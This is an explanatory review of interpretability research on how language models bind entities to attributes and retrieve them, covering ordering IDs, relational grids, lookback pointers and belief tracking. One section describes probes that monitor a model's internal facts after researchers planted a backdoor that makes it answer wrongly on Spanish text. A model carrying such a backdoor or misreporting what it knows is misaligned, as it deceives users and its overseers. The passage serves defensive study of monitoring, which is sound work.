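Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on. Each list ended with an incomplete sentence about one box. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly at layer 8, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they were first mentioned. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

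Moving a vector along this direction changes the model's answer, but the control is approximate. When the question was about Box Z, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", the third object. A third step left the answer at "map", and the next three produced "string", "watch" and "meat", but no step produced "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest that this happens because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next.

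A box's place in the list usually goes together with its position in the text. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues added opening phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", which push every later word back without changing the order of the boxes. The value along the direction was strongly correlated with the order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the phrase. This also helps explain why names could trade apparent positions in Feng and Steinhardt's earlier experiment without affecting the answers, since each name's vector already contained its place in the order before they moved it.

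But two things can come at the same place in a list without belonging together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the sentences to remove the relation between objects and boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering IDs of the apple and Box E still matched almost as well as before. The direction therefore encodes order, which is a good guide to binding in tidy lists, but not whether the text relates the two things. The study examined only the words in the question (or its equivalent for objects), so it does not show how the words in the list get their ordering IDs. The same pattern appeared in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

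Feng and Steinhardt found that in LLaMA-13b, many combinations of tag vectors also work as tags if they are far enough apart, but the model can only guess between tags that are close together. If tags are based on order, neighbouring entities in a long list could therefore be hard to tell apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, where models supplement it with other mechanisms.

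### Several facts about each person

One tag per person is not enough when a text gives a person several attributes of the same kind. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Austin and Berlin would both carry Jose's tag, so the model also needs to record which is Jose's birthplace and which is his home.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B record which attribute belongs to which entity using two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Entities and relations are each numbered in the order they are introduced. Berlin, for example, has the coordinates (2, 2) because it belongs to the second person and the second relation.

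To find these coordinates, the team collected the vectors at words such as "Berlin" from layer 15 and fitted a partial least squares regression, which looks for a few directions in the vectors that vary with the numbers to be predicted. Two to five directions were enough to predict both coordinates almost perfectly, but the regression no longer fit when the team shuffled the labels. The words formed a grid when plotted along the top two directions, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

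The models also use the grid to answer questions. The researchers asked analogy questions such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?", where the model has to infer from "Perm" that the question is about where people live. They then moved the vector at "Berlin" to many different points on the grid. The model favoured "Berlin" as the answer most strongly when the vector was in the cell for (2, 2), and this preference fell off smoothly as the vector moved away. Accuracy dropped when the researchers disturbed the vectors along the grid's directions, but changed little when they did so along random ones.

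They could also change the question's coordinates. If the example pairs Sean with Phoenix, the answer for Jose should be Austin. Moving the vector at "Phoenix" one step along the relation axis made the model favour Jose's second fact, Berlin, over Austin. This suggests that the model takes the relation from the example and the person from the question, combines them at the last token, and searches for a word with matching coordinates.

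The grid reflects more than word position. When a text reordered the facts about the later people, each relation kept roughly the number it had when it first appeared. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", were also close together. Across 13 arrangements of people and relations, the regression explained about 95% of the variation in the coordinates.

The evidence that different subjects share one grid is weaker. Directions learned from texts about one subject often predicted the coordinates poorly in texts about another, until Dai and colleagues shifted the vectors to align the two grids. They calculated the shift from pairs of cells whose coordinates they already knew, so some of the improvement may come from the method rather than from a shared grid. The main texts were also all synthetic, although a language model had paraphrased some to make them more natural.

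### Two entities at one token

A word's vector can also contain information about a neighbouring entity. For example, Bogdan and Lindsey decoded Alice's trait from Bob's tokens in Qwen3-32B. Their main tool, a *multi-slot probe*, tests whether the model encodes the trait the same way in Alice's tokens as in Bob's.

They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences and one of 15 traits for each character. They took the vector $h_t$ at every full stop from layer 45 of 64, and trained the probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. An ordinary probe would learn one direction for "tall". This one has $K$ separate classifiers, or slots, and learns which to use for each character at each point:

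$$\alpha_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t),\qquad p_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

$W_k$ contains slot $k$'s directions for the 15 traits, $R_e$ determines the weight $\alpha$ of each slot when the probe predicts the trait of character $e$, and $p$ is the prediction.

With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, and four slots to 56.3%. The slots had no assigned roles, but one specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. The scores are low overall because most characters further back, except the first in the list, were hard to read. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B also gained about 15 to 17 percentage points from a second slot.

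The current-entity and prior-entity slots use almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. Two traits, such as "brave" and "ambitious", can also be similar in one slot but not in the other, and the correlation between the slots' patterns of similarity was only 0.34. The model can therefore represent "Bob is cool" and "the previous character is tall" in one vector without mixing them up.

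The prior-entity slot helps the model compare neighbours. Bogdan and Lindsey also asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. When they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" in Bob's description, the model became more likely to report a conflict. The effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLP layers at that word, but not when they changed the keys and values that later tokens attend to. The model seems to make the comparison at the word "cool", where both traits are present.

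The model does not use the prior-entity slot for questions about a single character, such as whether anyone is tall. Patching Bob's tokens also had no effect when the model had to name the tall character, and changing the slot had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

Some sentences seem to require a model to record two full bindings at one word. An example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." If asked what Bob prepares, the model should answer "drinks", but at the word "food" it has to record both that Alice prepares food and that Bob consumes it. Bogdan and Lindsey tested 400 such prompts, requiring the model to choose between the two objects immediately. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a model that records only one of the two bindings at each object can reach 75%.

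Qwen3-32B was barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one binding at each name.

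These comparisons support the idea that two bindings at one word are difficult, but the original sentences are also much less common in ordinary writing than either alternative, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap. The stronger models may succeed by storing two bindings in one vector, or by placing one at "food" and the other at the full stop, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not look inside these models to find out. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the difficulty by restating each fact in a separate sentence.

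### Reading whole facts from the activations

If a model stores words and tags separately, a researcher who can read both should be able to reconstruct complete facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu-2-13b. Each of their texts gives six facts, the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

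The method first uses simple linear probes to find the tokens that represent a name, country, occupation or food, and to identify which one each token represents. It then assigns each attribute to the name with the most similar tag. If the tag for "nurse" is more similar to the tag for "Greg" than to the tag for "Laura", the method outputs that Greg works as a nurse.

Finding the part of the activations that contains the tags took more work. Feng and colleagues moved the tags of both people to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. They then considered small changes $x$ to the names' vectors and $y$ to the attributes' vectors, in opposite directions for the two people, and measured the average probability $F(x,y)$ of a correct answer. A change to the names alone does not help, since there is nothing for it to match. The probability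 rises only when $x$ and $y$ fit together, and the second derivative captures which directions do:

$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y)$$

The 50 most important directions of this matrix, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap the tags of two people. These directions also worked for a third person, although Feng and colleagues had calculated them from texts about two people. The method scores how well two tokens match by comparing their vectors along these directions only.

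They trained the probes on sentences from a fixed template, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They also tried to make the model answer wrongly. In one test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish, as an attacker might do to plant a backdoor. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right.

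| Text | Condition | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | Normal | 100% | 97% |
| Template sentences | "Opposite" instruction | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | Normal | 93% | 55% |
| Short stories | "Opposite" instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | Normal | 40% | 26% |
| Spanish stories | "Opposite" instruction | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish stories | Backdoor | 0% | 9% |

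The instruction made the model's answers wrong but barely changed the probes' output. Because the model was following an instruction to answer the opposite, its answers are weak evidence of whether it understood the text. The instruction changed how the model used the facts, but not how it had recorded them.

The backdoor result looks poor because one mistake among six facts counts as failure. A more forgiving score divides the number of correct facts in the output by the number of distinct facts in either the output or the text. On this measure, the backdoor lowered the probes' score from 0.78 to 0.68 and the score of the model's answers from 0.78 to 0. Many of the probes' mistakes on the Spanish stories came from misidentifying words, especially foods, rather than from binding them to the wrong entity.

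Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model's biases affect its tags, using texts that state the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the tags and the model's answers were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the tags. Some of the bias therefore enters when the model records the facts, and some when it answers. In the same kind of test, the grid coordinates found by Dai and colleagues identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it did not.

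As a way to monitor models, the method is still limited to a small set of known words and to two people. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third.

### What makes binding IDs emerge in training

Nobody designs binding IDs into a language model, so something in training must favour them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for the cause by training small networks from scratch. Each training example gave two entity-attribute pairs, then repeated one entity as the question. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The real examples used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so the network could not memorise the answers.

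To test for binding IDs, they averaged the network's vectors at the final word over many examples that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. Replacing one average with the other should make the network give the other entity's attribute. They measured the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which this happened, on entities they had not used to calculate the averages.

The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens and close to 100% for all the larger vocabularies. It also fell from 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute to 44% when each token had a fixed role.

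The design of the network mattered much less. A transformer about the size of GPT-2 Small and a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, both reached 100%. A network can therefore learn something like binding IDs without attention, though this experiment can't show that large language models learned theirs for the same reason. Every example had the same five-word layout, so the first pair was always in the first two positions. The networks may have learned a code for position, which filler words would disrupt, though they wouldn't disrupt the ordering IDs in Llama2-7B.

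Data variety also doesn't explain the effect of model size. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, yet Feng and Steinhardt found clearer binding IDs in the larger ones. Li and Webb found nearly the opposite in a related task, in which networks had to continue a pattern such as A-B-A with new words. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% by the time it had learned the task. One with 86 million parameters learned the task sooner, but its flip rate at that point was 0% because it was using a statistical shortcut. It developed the abstract solution only after much more training.

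## How does a model find the right entity when it is asked?

Suppose a text lists the object in each of seven boxes, including an apple in Box F, and ends with "Box F contains the". The model's record of what is in Box F sits at earlier tokens, but it predicts the next word from the vector at the last token. Attention heads have to bring "apple", rather than one of the other six objects, to the last token.

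Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how LLaMA-7B finds the right entity. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes in clauses such as "the apple is in Box F", and no object changed boxes. Each clause named the object before the box, but the question named the box first, so the model could not answer by finding the same words earlier in the text and copying what came next. LLaMA-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

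### Four groups of attention heads

The team found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the answer. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the result, 72 of the model's 1,024 heads remained. The table shows how information moves from the list to the answer, with layers numbered 0 to 31.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Token where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
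| Structure Reader | 5 | 8–12 | "F" in the list | Collect information from the clause about Box F |
| Position Detector | 20 | 1–13 | "F" in the question | Read from the "F" in the list and encode the object's place |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | 11–19 | Last token | Bring that place to the end of the text |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | 14–29 | Last token | Attend to "apple" and copy it |

The Position Transmitters affect the Value Fetchers' queries, which determine where these heads attend. They therefore copy the word "apple" directly from its own token to the end of the text, so it does not pass through the letter F.

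To check what the heads encode, the team patched their outputs from one text into another. In the first text, a book was in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question was about Box C. In the second, a document was in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question was about Box X. If a group of heads encodes the object itself, patching its output into the second text should change the answer to "computer". If it encodes the object's position in the list, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the second text.

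By this kind of test, 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters encode the place, and all 40 Value Fetchers encode the object. The team could not establish what the Structure Readers encode, and named them after the tokens they attend to.

The 72 heads can do the task by themselves. When the team replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%, while random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. But the circuit is incomplete, because heads outside it can do a little of what the Position Transmitters do. With the Position Transmitters switched off, the full model still got 23% right, compared with 2% for the isolated circuit.

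### What fine-tuning changed

The same team compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it on the box task. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, scored 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B scored 82%, although they were fine-tuned on arithmetic, which does not involve boxes.

The arithmetic models used the same method as LLaMA-7B. The 72 heads from LLaMA-7B scored 73% by themselves in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, almost nine tenths of the full models' scores. Searching for each model's circuit from scratch turned up 175 heads in each model. In Goat-7B's circuit, 54 of the original 72 heads stayed in their old groups, and the added heads performed the same functions.

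The team then gave the same text to LLaMA-7B and the arithmetic model, and copied the output of a group of heads from the arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers' output raised LLaMA-7B to the level of the fine-tuned model, which is not very surprising because that output is close to being the answer. Copying the Position Transmitters' output also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because it shows that the arithmetic models encode an object's place more clearly, and in a form that LLaMA-7B can already use.

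LLaMA-7B already had much of the ability. Keeping only the heads of Goat-7B's circuit active in LLaMA-7B, with LLaMA-7B's own weights, raised accuracy from 66% to 77%. Some of the other heads had apparently been reducing accuracy.

### Pointers and addresses

In this circuit, a position in the list works like a reference that the model looks up at the end. The later paper by Prakash and colleagues describes a general form of this process, called a *lookback*. It resembles a cloakroom ticket system, in which an attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to the guest.

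A lookback has four parts. The *source reference* is a piece of information at an early token, such as the ordering ID of a character. Attention heads copy it to two later tokens. One copy, the *address*, is stored alongside the information the model will retrieve, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, is at the token where the model will need the payload. A head at that token forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address. If they match, the head attends to the address and copies the payload to the current token. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as the head's matrices map them to similar vectors.

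Prakash and colleagues studied this in stories about beliefs. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and under the instructions, characters only have beliefs about what they do or see. The answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes the cup contains.

The team proposes that the model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks:

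- **Binding lookback.** The vector at "coffee" contains the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, as the second character and the second container. They form the address. The payload is coffee's own ordering ID, as the second drink. The question brings the IDs of Carla and the cup to the final colon, where they act as the pointer and retrieve "second drink".
- **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the ordering ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word.

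### An answer that matches neither story

This account predicts that, for a while, the vector at the final colon contains "second drink" but not yet "coffee". To test this, the team paired each original story with a new one that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. In the example, Carla's cup now comes first and contains tea. The question is the same, but the right answer changes from "coffee" to "tea".

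They then copied the vector at the final colon from the model's run on the new story into its run on the original. If the vector already contains the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for the original and doesn't appear in the new story.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the answer "beer". Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

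Two further experiments located the earlier steps. In one, the team reversed the order of the story's two sentences and copied each drink's vector from the reversed story onto the same word in the original. This changed only the words' ordering information, but the answer switched to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

The other experiment tested whether the model makes two copies of each reference. The team swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. When they kept the drinks' vectors fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the wrong drink. When they let the drinks' vectors change too, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer mostly stayed the same.

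| Layers | Tokens | Contents, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs (source reference) |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | IDs of character and container (address), ID of the drink (payload) |
| 34–52 | Final colon | ID of the right drink (pointer) |
| After 56 | Final colon | The right word |

The vector at the colon changes from layer to layer, holding first a reference and then a word. This change is part of the model's search for an answer and doesn't alter the records at the drink tokens.

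Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions about the stories correctly. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so the results only describe how it reaches correct answers. The team found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also found them in a version of the stories with three characters, which they tested only on the Qwen model.

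They also tried some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer again appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the word itself appeared after layer 59, but the model encoded the pointer along very different directions from those in the restaurant stories. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both sets of stories but to encode "first" and "second" differently in each.

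### When one character sees another act

When a restaurant story also states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "coffee" instead of "unknown". This looks like a real update, since a later sentence adds to the beliefs of a character introduced earlier.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles it with a third lookback. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom, which encodes the relation between the observer and the observed. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, an attention head brings information about Carla to the question.

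To test this, the team took activations from a story where the character can see the other's actions and copied them into one where the character can't. They then checked whether "unknown" changed to the drink that the character would have seen:

- Copying only the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23.
- Copying only the question and the answer prompt worked after layer 31.
- Copying both worked at every layer from about layer 10 on.

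Between layers 24 and 31, changing only one of the two places was not enough. The team attributes this to a pointer and an address that no longer match. But the result would be the same if heads copied the information from the visibility sentence to the question in stages over those layers, because changing one place would then replace only part of it. The evidence for a pointer and an address is therefore weaker here than in the experiment that produced "beer".

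The payload is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is Carla's ordering ID, because the effect weakened when they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, including the one about the observed character. Their stories had only two characters, so they could not distinguish this from other possibilities. Stories with three characters might have settled the question, but none of the three models they tested could reliably answer visibility questions about such stories.

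Still, the experiments narrow down which record changes. The vector at "coffee" can't change, because it comes before the visibility sentence, so it still links the coffee to Carla and the cup. At the visibility sentence, the model adds a record of who sees whom, and its effect reaches the question and the answer prompt by layer 31. If the payload is Carla's ordering ID, the model can then match the question about Bob to the record it made for Carla. There is no sign in the experiments that the model stores a separate belief for Bob and rewrites it. This fits query-time assembly better than a running state. But the question comes right after the visibility sentences, so we can't tell from these stories whether the model would have worked out Bob's new belief earlier if the text had gone on.

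*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports further evidence that models look up beliefs when they need them. In the study's texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral.

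They also used texts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. They searched for a few directions in the model's activations that control which colour it names, then swapped the activations along those directions between texts. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief had 85% to 95% of their normal effect on questions about the cup's real colour. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep beliefs and facts in separate places.

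A small part of the vector at the end of the question selects whether the model reads the cup's real colour or the colour Anna believes it to be. Steele and colleagues copied this part from a text about another object in another colour. The copy switched the answer from the real colour to the believed one, or the reverse, in every case. The answer never became the colour from the other text, so this part of the vector does not contain a colour itself.

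The researchers conclude that the model rereads the colour from the text when a question requires it. But they did not find the heads that compute what Carol believes from what she saw, so their results don't confirm the visibility ID.

### Three ways to point at an answer

The restaurant stories have two or three characters, so the positions "first", "second" and "third" are easy to tell apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested longer lists and found that order is only one of three signals models use to retrieve an answer.

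Their example is a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second text into the model's run on the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the word. The new answer shows what kind of pointer the vector contains:

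- **Jam** means a *positional* pointer. Ann comes second in the second text, and the second person in the first text loves jam.
- **Ale** means a *lexical* pointer. The vector contains the name from the question, Ann, and Ann loves ale in the first text.
- **Pie** means a *reflexive* pointer. The vector points directly to the answer from the second text, pie, and the model finds that word in the first text.

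If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

The answer "pie" could also mean that the model had already retrieved the word and was about to output it. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which is not in the first text. At the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector contained only a pointer, which would have nothing to match in the first text. One layer later it did answer "cod", so by then the vector contained the word itself.

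A reflexive pointer is useful because of the causal rule. If the question is who loves tea, the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the text, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, and a head can't find Tim by searching for tea. Instead, the token "tea" in the list picks up a pointer to Tim, the "tea" in the question copies that pointer, and the last token follows it to Tim.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by blocking attention in the box task. When the question named a box and asked for its contents, they stopped the box's letter in the question from attending to the same letter in the list and the token just after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the question named an object and asked for its box, they stopped the object's token in the question from attending to any entity in the list, and the model was still right 90% of the time. LLaMA-7B's circuit fits this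 pattern. The object also came before the box in its lists, and the Position Detectors had to read from the box letter's earlier mention.

### Which signal counts in a long list

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks about subjects such as boxes, sports and Python dictionaries. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each a set of entities that belong together, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

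At the start and end of a list, the models almost always followed the positional pointer. In the middle, the positional pointer accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were explained by the lexical and reflexive pointers, and the rest were mostly entities from groups close to the one the positional pointer indicated. The models relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group, on the lexical pointer when it came last, and on both when it came in between.

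To describe how the signals combine, the researchers built a causal model that gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of exactly one group. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of the neighbours. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list:

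$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. The researchers fitted the weights and the curve to Gemma-2-2b's answers after patches that made the three pointers disagree, and tested the fit on combinations they had held out. The table compares the probabilities that each version predicts with those of the language model. A score of 1 means that they are identical.

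| Version of the causal model | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only position, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Only position, as an exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

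This is the 95% agreement the researchers report. It measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of answers the causal model predicts. They compare it with an average of 0.44 for a model that uses only an exact position, which they call the prevailing view. The comparison is harsh because a model that always puts all its probability on one group scores lower than one that spreads it evenly. Position scores much higher when modeled as a bell curve, so part of the improvement comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise, and part from adding the other two signals.

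### Errors in the middle of a list

If the positional signal is vague in the middle of a list, a model that makes a mistake there should tend to give the attribute of a nearby entity, such as the contents of the eighth or tenth box instead of the ninth. After the patches, Gemma-2-2b's answers did cluster around the group that the positional pointer indicated, and became rarer with distance from it.

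In ordinary text, however, all three pointers indicate the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated. In one of their box experiments, the model was 98% accurate before they intervened. Imprecise position information therefore causes few mistakes as long as the lexical or reflexive signal is clear. The patching experiments show which mistakes to expect when those signals are weak, but not how often models make them.

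Adding entities should also cause a model more trouble than adding words. The positional signal in the middle of the list became less reliable as the researchers lengthened it from three groups to 20. When they added filler sentences to the shorter lists until all the texts were equally long, the results hardly changed, so the number of entities mattered more than the length of the text.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how the number of entities affects accuracy. They gave open models lists of entities, each paired with a task, and asked for one entity's task. For each model, they found the shortest list at which accuracy fell more than halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For most of the Pythia models, this took only three to six pairs, and the 12-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1.4-billion-parameter one.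 Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. Among 11 models with up to three billion parameters, a finer measure of the same halfway point grew roughly with the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size raised it by about three quarters. The scores are averages over all positions in a list, so they don't show whether the mistakes were in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested very long texts, with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups and about 10,000 tokens in total. In Gemma-2-2b, the lexical signal became weaker and the model relied more on position, but the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that these two changes could explain why models often use information from the middle of a long text less well than information near its start or end, an effect known as "lost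 in the middle". However, they tested the longest texts on only one small model and the box task.

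## When the situation changes, does the model rewrite what it has stored?

The attention heads and pointers described so far find facts in texts where little changes. When someone moves an object, the record of its old location stays in the activations. A model must then either keep track of the current state as it reads or combine the old record with the move when it answers. Experiments on open models mostly support combining them at answer time (query-time assembly). The models do store some information at the sentence that describes a change, but it seems to cover only what that sentence says about the event.

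### Seven boxes with changing contents

Tang and colleagues tested this on box stories with three kinds of change. In one story, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the clock and the jar in Box 2, and so on up to Box 6. Someone then puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Each story had up to 12 changes.

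The models were Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Even the largest needed worked examples to do the task well. After one change to the box in question, Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents 28.8% of the time when it just continued the text, and 91.3% of the time after two worked examples. The figures for CodeLlama-13B were 5.1% and 16.1%, but it started its answer with a correct object 91% of the time after a single addition and 84% after a single removal. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B because it can handle single operations and takes fewer resources to study than the 70B model.

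If the model keeps a running state, the vector at the last token should show where every object is. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes correctly located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects (guessing would give about 12%). The local probes, which cover only the box in question, reached nearly 90% (guessing would give 50%). The mention probes also did well. The vector therefore contains a list of the story's objects but doesn't group them by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

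The 90% figure slightly overstates how well the local probes do, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. The record of the relevant box is much clearer than the record of the others, but it is still noisy.

Tang and colleagues then tested the layer-by-layer account by training separate probes for the box's contents before and after each change. If the account is right, the original contents should be easiest to read in the lower layers and the final contents in the higher ones. But in both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, all the versions became readable at around the same layers, and the outdated versions were less readable. Successive versions share many objects, so a probe for an outdated version can partly succeed by reading the final one. This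 overlap would also hide small differences in the layers at which the versions become readable.

### Adding an object

Tang and colleagues used path patching to study how CodeLlama-13B handles "Put the watch into Box 1". They traced two circuits, one for the object originally in the box and one for the added object. Both resemble the circuit that finds objects in lists that don't change, with four groups of attention heads that pass along an object's position in the text and finally copy the word.

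The two circuits share most of the heads that act at the end of the text. They use mostly different heads to read the sentence about the box, but these heads do the same job, since the researchers could substitute one set for the other with little loss. Both circuits send the object's place along the same directions in the residual stream. The model seems to store the "put" sentence as another statement of what is in Box 1, alongside the original statement, without merging the two.

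CodeLlama-13B's mistakes fit this. After one addition, it usually listed the original objects or the added one, but rarely both, so its list was complete only 19% of the time. Very few of the objects it named were wrong. It would be odd for the model to output only half of the list if it had stored a single updated list for Box 1.

### Removing an object from every box

Removal is harder to explain, because the statement that the jar is in Box 2 stays in the activations and something has to stop the model from using it. Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama-13B gave an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing that object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story, probably because it made clearer that the answer should be an object. The removed object's score rose much less, so that object fell in the ranking.

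The removed object's chances as an answer fell most when the question was about the box that had held it, but they also fell when the question was about a different box. If the jar was never in Box 0, a removal that applied only to Box 2 should not change the jar's chances as an answer about Box 0.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model marks the object with a *remove tag*, which makes that object a less likely answer to any question. Their erasing experiments showed that the tag that matters is at the object word. This tag has to be crude because of the causal rule. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model reaches "jar" before "Box 2", so the vector at "jar" can't depend on which box the sentence names. The signal at the box number is more specific, but the model doesn't seem to rely on it. That signal also becomes harder to read as operations accumulate, while the signal at the object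 word stays stable.

This shortcut never causes a mistake in the box stories because every object exists only once, so removing the jar from every box gives the same answers as removing it from Box 2. A high score therefore can't show that a model keeps track of which box an object left.

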